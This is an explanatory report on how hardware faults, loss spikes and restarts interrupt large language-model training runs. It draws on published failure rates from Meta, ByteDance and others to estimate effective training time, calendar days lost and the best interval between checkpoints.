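# Loss spikes, hardware failures and restarts in large AI training runs, and the calendar time they cost

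## How a large training run works and why one fault can stop it

Training is the stage at which an AI model acquires its abilities. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. This takes thousands of specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) working together for weeks or months. A training run is a single effort to train a model, including all interruptions and restarts.

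Large training runs are interrupted often. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plots ten days of a run on 1,000 GPUs at TikTok's parent company. Those ten days contained 28 separate stretches of training. Some breaks came from infrastructure faults, and others came from engineers deliberately stopping the run to change something. Every break adds calendar time. Following a single step of training helps show how much, and why a fault in one chip affects the other 999.

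### One training step

In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) released the logs and settings for a family of models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 375 billion weights and went through 450,000 steps of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each step used a batch of 33.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), divided into 4,096 passages of 8,192 tokens each.

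A step goes roughly like this:

1. Each group of chips takes its own share of the batch and runs the model over it, predicting every next token.
2. The group compares the predictions with the real text and works backward through the model to get a gradient, which tells, for every weight, how the prediction error would change if that weight moved a little.
3. The groups exchange their gradients and combine them, so that all of them end up with the gradient for the whole batch.
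4. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, updates the weights. The next step begins from the new weights.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts its data, and training adjusts the model to lower it. For a language model, the loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The largest K2-Horizon model averaged a loss of 0.88 near the end of its first phase, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the right token.

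The learning rate sets how far the weights move in response to a given gradient. The K2 Team raised it from near zero to 0.00014 over the first 4,500 steps, then kept it there for the rest of pre-training, except during a second short warm-up.

The gradient norm is the overall size of the update signal in one step, calculated as the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. Teams watch it and usually cap it. The K2 Team scaled down any gradient whose norm exceeded 1.0, which happened on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second.

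Adam, the standard optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which evens out the size of the changes across weights. The averages take up a lot of memory; Wan and colleagues put Adam's memory use at six times that of the weights. A run that loses the averages can't resume exactly where it stopped.

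The steps have to happen in order. Step 1,001 needs gradients taken at the weights that step 1,000 produced, so nobody can hand it to a second building full of chips and run both steps at once. A team can put more data into each step and take fewer steps, but that has a price. When the K2 Team halved the batch size in small test models, at a fixed ratio of data to model size, the final training loss came out 2.7 to 5.1% lower. (On validation data the gain was smaller, and at one of the three model sizes it disappeared.)

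### Why one missing chip stops the rest

A single fault spreads through the exchange of gradients. The update needs every group's contribution, so groups that finish early wait for the rest. In this arrangement, called synchronous training, all chips must finish each step together, so one failed chip stops them all. Most large-scale systems work this way, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), an account of training at Meta.

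The GPUs within each group also depend on one another, because a model of this size doesn't fit on one GPU. The finished weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, and each GPU in the cluster has 141 gigabytes of memory, which also has to hold gradients and Adam's averages during training. The K2 Team therefore split the model up so that each GPU permanently held only a thin slice of the weights and averages. During the calculation, the GPUs sent one another the slices they needed, one layer at a time. If one GPU fails, its slice becomes unavailable, and the others in its group can't complete their predictions, let alone combine their gradients.

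Other layouts are less brittle on paper. *SPARe* (2026), a proposal for fault-tolerant training on very large clusters, starts from an arrangement in which each group of hundreds to a few thousand GPUs holds one full copy of the model, called a replica. One broken machine typically interrupts its whole replica, but the other replicas still have everything they need. What stops them is partly software. As Salpekar and colleagues explain, the libraries that move data between chips typically require a complete list of participants at the start, and changing the list means that every chip has to set up its connections again. (Some teams have built systems that train on without the missing replica. That takes a good deal of special engineering.)

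When a machine fails in an ordinary synchronous run, the whole run halts, software or engineers replace the machine, and all the chips restart from the same checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run's full state: the weights, the optimizer's averages, and the run's position in the training data. Without checkpoints, a fault on day 60 would send the run back to day 1.

Saving takes time too, so teams usually space out their checkpoints. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes or 100 steps as typical intervals, and the K2 Team saved about every 250 steps. At Meta a step takes about 20 seconds and the system saves every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes. If every chip has to return to the last checkpoint, a fault at a random moment destroys half an interval of work on average, which in Meta's case is about 17 minutes on every chip in the run.

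### Three ways to lose time

A run can stand still, repeat steps, or run slowly.

A training run stands still from the fault until training resumes. Engineers or software must notice the fault, find the machine responsible, replace it and reload the checkpoint. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that reloading alone took 33 minutes on average on a run with 504 GPUs, which is small by current standards. Training also paused for 18 to 32 seconds each time a checkpoint was saved, even when nothing had broken.

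After a restart, which means resuming from the latest checkpoint, the run must redo the steps it had completed since that checkpoint. On the 504-GPU run, repeating these steps took 0.98 hours per failure, nearly twice as long as reloading. A rollback resumes from an earlier checkpoint, so it discards more work. Teams mostly roll back because of a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss above its recent level.

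Slow machines cause the least visible loss. Because all chips wait for the slowest, one slow machine can hold back thousands of others. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examined records of training jobs on a production cluster and found such slowdowns in 42.5% of the jobs. Across all the jobs, they wasted 10.4% of the GPU-hours. In jobs that had slowed down more than threefold, fewer than 3% of the workers were responsible. Those few are hard to find because, as Wan and colleagues point out, every machine's throughput falls at the same time.

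### From percentages to days

Engineers sum up the damage in one number, the effective training time ratio (ETTR): productive training time divided by the wall-clock time of the run. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, a study of two Meta clusters, count as unproductive the repeated steps, the restart work and the time spent writing checkpoints, along with any time the job sits in a queue. For a long run with little queueing they derive an approximation:

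ETTR ≈ (1 − (u + Δ/2) / MTTF) / (1 + w/Δ)

In this formula, u is the time a restart takes, Δ is the interval between checkpoints, w is the time it takes to write one, and MTTF is the mean time to failure, the average time a job runs before an unplanned interruption. The Δ/2 term is the half interval of work that has to be repeated after a failure. A run that fails every 10 hours, restarts in 10 minutes, and spends 20 seconds writing a checkpoint every half hour has an ETTR of about 95%. Saving every two minutes would nearly eliminate the repeated work, but writing checkpoints would take so much time that the ETTR would drop to about 84%. The formula holds only while the time between failures is much longer than the time lost to each one.

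A percentage hides the thing that matters for a schedule, which is days. If a run needs P productive days, its wall-clock time is P/ETTR, and the difference between the two is the loss:

days lost = productive days × (1/ETTR − 1)

For a run that needs 90 productive days:

| ETTR | Days lost | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.8 | 92.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 80% | 22.5 | 112.5 |
| 44% | about 115 | about 205 |

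All four values have some basis in practice. Wan and colleagues reached up to 97% on a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues consider about 90% a reasonable target for the largest jobs their cluster could hold, around 12,000 GPUs. The two lower values come from Salpekar and colleagues. They kept 95 to 97% on about 32,000 GPUs but calculated 44% for synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs, where they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery each time. Letting the healthy replicas keep training during repairs raised the 44% to 80%.

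The numbers aren't strictly comparable. The 44% figure (8 good minutes out of every 18) includes only the time lost while the run is stopped, not the time spent repeating steps, so the true ratio would be lower. Kokolis and colleagues try to exclude failures caused by users' own code, which a team waiting for its model would want to include.

ETTR also barely reflects slow running, because a chip working at half speed still counts as productive. If a run needs 90 days at full speed but loses 10.4% of its chip time to stragglers, the average in the straggler study, it takes just over 100 days. Its ETTR can still be 100%.

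If the share of time spent productively stays the same, longer runs lose more days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimated that it would reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If 90% of a run's calendar time is productive, a run that needs nine months of productive time takes ten months.

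### When a lost day delays something else

Whether a lost day slows AI research depends on what work is waiting for the run. Serial delay is lost calendar time that pushes back this waiting work.

The K2-Horizon models were trained partly in sequence and partly in parallel. They went through pre-training, four stages of further training on longer texts, and a final stage that sharpened particular skills. Each stage started from the model the previous one produced, so a day lost in pre-training delays every later stage unless the team makes up the time elsewhere. In the final stage, the K2 Team trained five specialist versions of the largest model in parallel and then merged them. A day lost on one of the faster specialists does not delay the merge if that specialist still finishes before the slowest one.

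A stalled run wastes compute as well as time. If 9,600 GPUs produce nothing useful for 2.8 days, the owner loses about 640,000 GPU-hours. A company with enough money can rent or buy more compute, but the lost days are harder to recover. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls the underlying property serial depth: more computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but the chain of calculations inside each one finishes sooner only with better technology, such as faster chips.

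Not all of a run's duration delays progress, either, because researchers can keep improving the methods for the next model while the current one trains, as Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes. The note also illustrates how much run length could matter if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. In one of its simple models, progress becomes infinite in about 5 months if every improvement takes effect immediately. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30. These are toy numbers, as Forethought acknowledges.

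Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs, which can take three months or more, are probably the most important process that takes time no matter how capable the researchers are. They add that direct evidence on how much this would slow progress is lacking.

If AI systems did research at many times human speed, they might find a broken machine or the cause of a loss spike far sooner than an engineer could. But they would still have to wait for the chips to reload a checkpoint and repeat the lost training steps.

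## How often hardware fails and how the rate grows with the number of chips

The mean time to failure (MTTF) in the ETTR formula depends on how reliable each machine is and on how many machines the run needs. If each GPU server breaks down twice a year, a training run on ten servers would stop about once every 18 days, and a run on 2,000 would stop about 11 times a day.

### From one server to a whole run

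Failure studies usually count servers, also called nodes, rather than chips. A typical training server holds eight GPUs. Suppose that each server fails at an average rate r and that the run uses N servers. If servers fail independently and any one failure stops the run, then the run as a whole fails at the rate N·r, and

MTTF = 1 / (N·r)

In a short time dt, the probability that one server fails is about r·dt, so the probability that one of N servers fails is about N·r·dt. If r stays constant, the time until the next failure follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/(N·r), and the probability of running for a time t without a failure is e^(−N·r·t).

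Engineers usually give r as failures per 1,000 server-days. At a rate of 6.5, a single server fails once every 154 days on average, while a cluster of 2,048 such servers (16,384 GPUs) averages 13.3 failures a day, or one every 1.8 hours. The chance that the cluster runs for a whole day without a failure is about one in 600,000.

Doubling the number of servers halves the mean time to failure (MTTF) unless each server also becomes twice as reliable. This calculation needs to be checked against data from real clusters, where servers aren't equally reliable and failure rates change from month to month.

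### Meta's research clusters

The rate of 6.5 comes from the two Meta clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, both built with Nvidia A100 GPUs. Their data cover 11 months, 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. The larger cluster, RSC-1, has about 16,000 GPUs and runs all kinds of work, including language models. RSC-2 has about 8,000 and mostly runs computer vision research.

The estimate of the failure rate r is based on every job that used more than 128 GPUs. A failure meant that a server had stopped responding, or that a job had crashed and a critical health check had fired around the same time. Dividing the number of failures by the server-days of running time gave 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on RSC-1 and 2.34 on RSC-2.

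That is nearly a threefold difference between two clusters of the same design. The difference is probably real, since technicians also replaced GPUs about three times as often on RSC-1. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that the workloads on RSC-1 strain the GPUs more.

On RSC-1, the formula's predictions closely match the observed time to failure for jobs of 4 to 512 servers, or 32 to 4,096 GPUs. One number in the paper's text doesn't fit, because it gives an MTTF of 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs, while a rate of 6.5 implies about 29 hours. The largest jobs had about 4,096 GPUs, so the figures for larger jobs are projections. At the RSC-1 rate, the formula predicts 1.8 hours between failures at 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes at 131,072. At the RSC-2 rate, it predicts 5 hours at 16,384 GPUs and 38 minutes at 131,072.

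The failure rate also varied widely over the period, with the 30-day average on RSC-1 moving between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. A run on 16,384 GPUs would have failed every 4.7 hours at the lowest rate and every 40 minutes at the highest. The main cause changed too, from a driver bug in late 2023 to file-system problems in the spring of 2024 and then faulty network links on a handful of servers that summer. Some of the apparent increases occurred because each new health check revealed failures that engineers had previously missed.

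Most users of these clusters would hardly have noticed hardware failures, which hit about 0.2% of the jobs on RSC-1. But those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the GPU time, because large jobs are more likely to fail.

### Llama 3, the 2024 baseline

The best-known figures for a single large run come from Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of its pre-training on 16,384 H100 GPUs, during which the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for firmware upgrades or changes to the settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

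Only three interruptions in the 54 days required significant manual work. Automation handled the rest, so even in 2024 training rarely had to wait for an engineer to work out how to deal with an ordinary hardware failure.

The 419 unexpected interruptions averaged one every 3.1 hours, or 3.8 per 1,000 server-days. Wan and colleagues cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for the same run, but that figure is the 54 days divided by all 466 stops, including the planned ones. Counting only the 78% of unexpected interruptions attributed to hardware gives one hardware failure about every 4 hours.

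The paper's table of causes also contains an error that press reports have repeated. The table lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts add up correctly to 419, but the printed percentages add up to only about 95%. The error carries over into the text, which gives the share of unexpected interruptions caused by GPU problems of all kinds as 58.7% instead of 64% (268 out of 419).

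Meta's earlier OPT-175B model needed more restarts for the size of its training run than Llama 3 did. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on failures in data-centre networks, reports that OPT-175B needed a restart about every 14 hours on 992 A100 GPUs. That works out to about 14 restarts per 1,000 server-days, though some of them may have been deliberate.

### What changed at 32,000 GPUs

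Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job used twice as many GPUs as Llama 3, but the average time between interruptions fell only from 3.1 hours to about 2.5 because each server was more reliable. Hardware again caused 78% of the interruptions, though different parts failed than in the Llama 3 run.

The table below compares the causes of interruptions in the two jobs. The shares are calculated from the counts, and the rates for the later job depend on the assumption that its average of 2.3 covers the same interruptions as its list of causes.

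| Cause | Llama 3: count (share) | Per 1,000 server-days | Later job: count (share) | Per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 1.34 | 50 (7.4%) | 0.17 |
| GPU main memory | 72 (17.2%) | 0.65 | 155 (22.9%) | 0.53 |
| PCIe device | not listed | – | 122 (18.0%) | 0.41 |
| Kernel fault or system reboot | not listed | – | 77 (11.4%) | 0.26 |
| Communication timeout | 7 (1.7%) | 0.06 | 61 (9.0%) | 0.21 |
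| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 0.49 | 48 (7.1%) | 0.16 |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 0.29 | 42 (6.2%) | 0.14 |
| Silent data corruption and other numerical errors | 6 (1.4%) | 0.05 | 37 (5.5%) | 0.13 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 0.32 | 36 (5.3%) | 0.12 |
| Everything else | 65 (15.5%) | 0.59 | 50 (7.4%) | 0.17 |
| All | 419 | 3.8 | 678 | 2.3 |

Faulty GPUs used to be the top cause and now rank fourth, and the rate of these faults per server has fallen to about an eighth of what it was. Salpekar and colleagues credit work on specific kinds of failure and a policy of quickly isolating GPUs that malfunction.

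The high-bandwidth memory beside each GPU's processor is now the leading cause of failures. Memory faults also fell by about a fifth per server, but they now rank first because faulty GPUs declined much more.

Faults in PCIe devices (PCIe connects a server's main board to its GPUs, drives and network cards) rose from negligible to 18%. In some cases the GPUs reported errors. Others came from a firmware bug that switched solid-state drives to read-only, so a fault counted as hardware can have a software cause.

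The rise in communication timeouts is harder to interpret. A timeout means that one chip has waited too long, typically several minutes, for a data exchange with the others to finish. The network may have failed, or another machine may have crashed or got stuck loading data. Kokolis and colleagues warn that engineers easily blame the wrong component.

### Every 50 minutes or every 18?

At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes. But Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes for a run of that size. That is 80 failures a day, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers, nearly three times the rate of their own 32,000-GPU job. Both rates are per server, so something other than the number of machines must explain the difference.

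Here is what each of Meta's measured rates implies at larger sizes:

| Source of the rate | Failures per 1,000 server-days | Interval at 16,384 GPUs | Interval at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC-1 | 6.5 | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |
| Llama 3 | 3.8 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| RSC-2 | 2.34 | 5.0 hours | 49 minutes |
| 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 | 5.1 hours | 50 minutes |

The 18-minute figure may be a projection from the older RSC-1 rate in the first row. Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and production data in another. They ran only one short experiment at full scale, on 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, or 12,288 servers in total. At 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, that many servers would have one failure about every 18 minutes. The match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the figure reflects A100 machines doing mixed research work and is weak evidence about the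 H100 cluster in the experiment.

The rate could also actually be higher on a new cluster. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models with up to 40 billion weights, notes that training on a new cluster made faulty GPUs more likely. Meta's 2.3 comes from a recurring job whose operators had already isolated many bad GPUs, and a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs hasn't been through that process. A rate of 6.4 would also be well within RSC-1's range over a single year.

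Measured failure rates don't support the common suspicion that network links are a major cause of failures in large jobs. At the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and switches fail each month, according to figures cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. That corresponds to an average life of about 146 years per link, or one failure every 12 or 13 hours across 100,000 links. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for GPU clusters, cites an estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would see its first link failure in under half an hour, but this assumes that each link lasts five years on average.

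Meta's own figures also suggest that network faults alone don't explain the gap. The network faults in the 32,000-GPU job scale up to about 1.5 a day for 100,000 GPUs, while the gap is about 51 failures a day. Meta's largest cluster spans several buildings and needs extra switches and cables to join them, so its network could well fail more often, but it would have to fail more than 30 times as often to account for the gap.

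Salpekar and colleagues calculated 44% effective training time with a failure every 18 minutes. With a failure every 50 minutes and the same recovery time, the figure would be 80%. A run that needs 90 productive days would then lose about 22 days instead of 115, not counting time spent repeating steps. Until someone publishes failure counts from a long run at this scale, the 44% is best treated as a pessimistic estimate.

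### Stops that hardware doesn't cause

Wan and colleagues at ByteDance counted 55,365 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. Their data give a broader picture than Meta's and are sorted by symptom, whereas Meta sorted its interruptions by cause. The data don't include how many servers each job used or for how long, so we can't calculate a failure rate per server, but they do show how many different problems stop a job.

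The largest group, 36.1%, is CUDA errors, which come from the software layer that programs use to run on Nvidia's GPUs. Overloaded processors account for 11.0%, exhausted main memory for 10.1%, hangs, in which the job stops progressing but reports no error, for 9.9%, and full disks for 5.0%.

In 17.3% of the entries, engineers had stopped the job themselves to change its code or data. In the Llama 3 run, planned stops made up 10% of the total. Mean time to failure (MTTF) excludes these stops, so a run stops more often than its MTTF suggests.

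It is often hard to tell the cause of a failure from its symptom. Wan and colleagues traced the causes of one month of incidents with three typical symptoms, in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. The infrastructure caused 21 of the 26 hangs, and users' own code caused the other 5. But users' code caused 41 of the 62 crashes in which a program had accessed memory it shouldn't have, an error that can look like a broken GPU.

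For the same reason, percentages from different tallies are hard to compare. Wan and colleagues list GPU memory errors as 0.3% of incidents. Another ByteDance breakdown, reproduced in *From Detection to Recovery*, puts them at 38.9% for clusters of about 1,500 servers. The GPUs probably don't differ that much. An error classified under GPU memory in one system may be classified as a CUDA error in another, and the mix of jobs also differs.

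Even a real hardware fault doesn't always leave the hardware broken. A GPU can contain a memory error by shutting down the affected program and retiring the bad memory, and a network link can drop out briefly and come back. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and it cites a study on 256 GPUs in which the share was 73%. The share evidently depends heavily on the cluster.

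### A few bad machines

Some servers fail far more often than others, although the formula assumes that failures are random across servers. Kokolis and colleagues searched Meta's research clusters for "lemon nodes", servers that repeatedly cause jobs to fail but pass routine health checks. They found 40, including 24 on the RSC-1 cluster. Those 24 were 1.2% of the cluster's servers but affected 13% of its daily jobs. Dealing with the lemon nodes cut the failure rate of large jobs (512 GPUs or more) from 14% to 4%.

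A faulty machine can interrupt the same job repeatedly because the scheduler can assign it to that job again right after a failure. One 1,024-GPU job on Meta's clusters failed and went back into the queue 35 times. In the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced the 37 interruptions from numerical errors to only seven servers.

*From Detection to Recovery* reports a similar figure for exclusions, meaning the times that a server was left out of a large training session. On a cluster of 63 servers with 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, 3 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. An excluded server hadn't necessarily failed, because the operators often gave suspect servers small jobs on purpose, worried that they would slow down the others in a large one. This explains nearly all of the time that two of the three servers were left out, and about 69% for the third.

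The operators could trace ten failures to specific servers through their error codes, and none of the three servers caused any of them. One other server caused three of the ten, and another caused two on the same day. So failures did cluster on this system, but on different servers from those identified by the exclusion figure.

This means r depends partly on how well a company runs its cluster. If one server in a hundred fails 50 times as often as the others, it causes a third of all failures, and removing it raises the MTTF by half without any improvement in the chips. Finding such servers takes time because their failures look like chance until enough have accumulated. Kokolis and colleagues used 28 days of records to identify the bad servers.

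### Newer chips

Newer GPUs have more memory and more connections, so each one has more parts that can fail. Kim and colleagues cite a production study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on H100s as on A100s. The H100s had 96 gigabytes of memory and the A100s had 40, so the larger memory would explain most of the difference.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examined two and a half years of error logs from 1,168 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its main finding, that the memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, seems to contradict Meta's. The weakest part was a small helper processor that takes over tasks from the driver. More than 99% of its errors left the GPU in an error state that made the job fail.

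Both findings can be true, because the studies counted different things on different machines. Cui and colleagues counted errors in logs, while Meta counted interruptions of a single huge job. Delta's A100s were busy about half of the time, and its H100s, still in early deployment, about a fifth, whereas Meta's training jobs keep the memory under load for weeks. The helper processor caused 17 of Llama 3's 419 interruptions, and on Meta's research clusters a driver update ended a surge in that processor's failures.

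The H100 servers in the Llama 3 run failed at a rate between those of Meta's two A100 clusters, so more memory errors don't necessarily mean more interruptions overall.

The 504-GPU cluster offers a first measurement for the B200, the successor to the H100. It recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or about 4.9 per 1,000 server-days. Errors in NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs of one server, were the most common identified type, with five cases. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 per 1,000 server-days. That range includes the Llama 3 rate, so these data can't show whether the B200 is less reliable than the H100. Training sessions ended abnormally, for any reason, once every 56 hours, or about 7 times per 1,000 server-days.

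Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs into a single rack-sized unit through NVLink. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that nobody had yet completed a large training run on these racks. They wrote that the copper connections at the back of the rack were still unreliable after extensive testing, and that operators complained that the diagnostic tools lagged behind. Their report covers the product's early months, and they expected the industry to fix the problems quickly.

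A more lasting difference is that a single fault can affect more GPUs. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* warns that with racks of this kind, operators have to think about groups of connected machines instead of single ones. If the failure rate per GPU stays the same, so does the run's MTTF. But a fault that takes down a whole rack removes 72 GPUs instead of 8, so the run needs a correspondingly larger reserve.

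## What happens between a fault and the resumed run

Restarting a synchronous run on about 100,000 GPUs takes Meta up to 10 minutes, even after considerable engineering to shorten it. In that time, software has to replace the broken machine, reconnect all the chips, load the checkpoint and complete an unusually slow first step. Before the restart can begin, the fault has to be detected and traced to a machine. Afterwards, the run has to repeat the steps it lost. Each stage has different bottlenecks, so speeding up one may do little to reduce the total time.

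### Noticing the fault and finding the machine

A program that crashes usually leaves an error message, and Wan and colleagues put the time to notice a crash at about a minute. If a network card dies in the middle of an exchange of gradients, there may be no message. The other chips wait for data that never arrives, which looks the same from outside as waiting for a chip that is slightly late. The software therefore waits a long time before timing out, by default about 10 minutes in PyTorch, a widely used training framework, and thousands of GPUs stand idle in the meantime.

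Teams can shorten the limit, but if they set it too low, a slow step triggers an unnecessary restart. Salpekar and colleagues chose 60 seconds for their fault-tolerant system, three times the length of a normal step.

Finding the machine typically takes another 2 to 15 minutes when the error message is clear, according to Wan and colleagues. At Meta, a diagnostic tool collects records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which chip the rest are waiting for. One analysis takes less than 5 seconds, even on 32,000 GPUs. Engineers tested the tool by causing about 1,500 faults on purpose in jobs with hundreds of GPUs. It picked out the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the rest. (Faults that corrupt the calculation without stopping it can take hours or days to trace.)

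### Getting a replacement

The simplest way to replace a broken machine is what Salpekar and colleagues call a cold restart. The system stops the job, returns every GPU to Meta's private cloud and requests a complete new set. This can take 5 minutes. The team can avoid most of that delay by keeping a few warm standbys, which are spare machines already set up and tested.

A fresh machine also needs its software installed. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) timed a conventional restart on a 128-GPU test cluster. Setting up the container, a packaged environment in which the training program runs, took 392 seconds, and installing the remaining software took another 421.

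Automatic restarts don't help much if the cause of the failure is still there. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, the scheduler retried failed jobs about every 11 minutes. Only four of the 12 series of retries succeeded, out of 73 attempts in all. The median downtime was still shorter than with manual restarts, at 1.9 hours compared with 3.3. Both figures are far above Meta's 10 minutes, so the times published by the largest companies are a poor guide to what a smaller operator should expect.

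### Rebuilding the connections

Once the machines are in place, the GPUs have to reconnect to one another. Most runs on Nvidia chips do this through NCCL, Nvidia's library for exchanging data between GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues measured this step with Meta's customised version of NCCL. It took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, nearly twelve times as long for about six times as many GPUs.

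*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), which describes Meta's version of the library, attributes the faster-than-proportional growth to operations that run one after another, network congestion and the amount of computation. It reports that standard NCCL takes more than 4 minutes on 96,000 GPUs and that Meta's version is up to 11 times faster. An elevenfold speedup would cut 4 minutes to about 22 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the 200 seconds that Salpekar and colleagues measured. Perhaps the largest speedup came at a different scale, or the two teams timed different versions.

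Some of this delay comes from avoidable design choices. *MegaScale* (2024), an earlier account of training at ByteDance, reports a set-up time of 1,047 seconds on only 2,048 GPUs. Each GPU belongs to several communication groups, and after setting up each group, every process waited for all the others in the job. The time spent waiting grew with the square of the number of GPUs. A first fix to the synchronisation software cut the set-up time to 361 seconds. Engineers then reordered the groups so that far fewer waits were needed, which cut it to under 5 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and under 30 seconds on more than 10,000.

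### Loading the checkpoint and taking the first step

Each GPU loads only its own part of the checkpoint, so loading doesn't have to get slower as the run uses more GPUs. At Meta, the combined time for starting PyTorch, loading the checkpoint and checking the machines' health barely changed with the number of GPUs.

Storage can still cause long delays. The 33-minute reloads on the 504-GPU cluster used an average of only 21.5% of the storage system's maximum read speed. Requests queued before reaching the storage, so faster disks would probably not have helped much.

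The first training step after a restart takes about 200 seconds at Meta's largest scale, compared with about 20 for a normal step, because the software has to compile parts of the program, fill a buffer with upcoming training data and set up the component that writes checkpoints. This first step and setting up the connections together take about 400 of the 600 seconds. Meta's breakdown starts with the replacement machine, so it probably excludes the time needed to notice the fault. The figures for each stage are rough, because some stages vary a lot and the experiments were too large for Salpekar and colleagues to repeat.

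Then come the repeated steps. At Meta's checkpoint interval they take about 17 minutes on average, longer than the whole 10-minute restart.

### How often to save

Saving more often reduces the repeated work but interrupts training more. Suppose that a run saves after every τ minutes of work, each save holds up training for δ minutes, a restart takes R minutes, and the run fails every M minutes on average (M is the MTTF). Saving then costs a fraction δ/τ of the working time. Each failure costs R plus half an interval of repeated work, and this happens once every M minutes. Adding these up gives

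lost fraction ≈ δ/τ + (τ/2 + R)/M

This is a simplified form of the ETTR formula from Kokolis and colleagues, with τ, δ and R in place of Δ, w and u. To find the best interval, take the derivative with respect to τ, which is −δ/τ² + 1/(2M), and set it to zero:

τ = √(2δM)

R drops out because a restart takes equally long however often the run saves.

Young published this rule in 1974 in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. The paper's example is an IBM 360/50 mainframe that took 15 seconds per checkpoint and averaged 14.72 hours between failures, and the formula gives a checkpoint interval of 21 minutes. Young treated failures as random but said they tend to cluster in practice, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't.

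A modern run might fail every 3 hours, about as often as Llama 3's did, and need 30 seconds to save and 10 minutes to restart. The best interval between saves is then √(2 × 0.5 × 180), or about 13.4 minutes. Saving takes 3.7% of the time, repeated work another 3.7% and restarts 5.6%, for a total of about 13%.

The first two sources of lost time are equal at the best interval. A moderate error in the interval does little harm, since doubling it raises their sum by only a quarter, from 7.5% to 9.3%. A team can therefore choose a good interval from a rough estimate of its failure rate, which helps because that rate changes a lot from month to month.

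The table compares four versions of this run, assuming 90 productive days and 20-second steps. The last two rows assume a save after every step with 0.9% overhead, which ByteDance has achieved.

| Saves | Restart time | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated steps | Lost to restarts | Total | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes, 30 seconds each | 10 minutes | 1.7% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 16% | 16 |
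| Every 13.4 minutes, 30 seconds each | 10 minutes | 3.7% | 3.7% | 5.6% | 13% | 13 |
| Every step | 10 minutes | 0.9% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 7% | 6 |
| Every step | 1 minute | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% | 1.4 |

### When restart time dominates

At the best save interval, the fraction of time lost is √(2δ/M) + R/M. Making saves a hundred times faster cuts the first term to a tenth but leaves the second, the restart term, unchanged. In the table, restarts make up 43% of the loss with 30-second saves at the best interval, and 85% when the run saves at every step. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faulty machines, makes the similar point that frequent in-memory checkpoints shift the bottleneck toward diagnosis.

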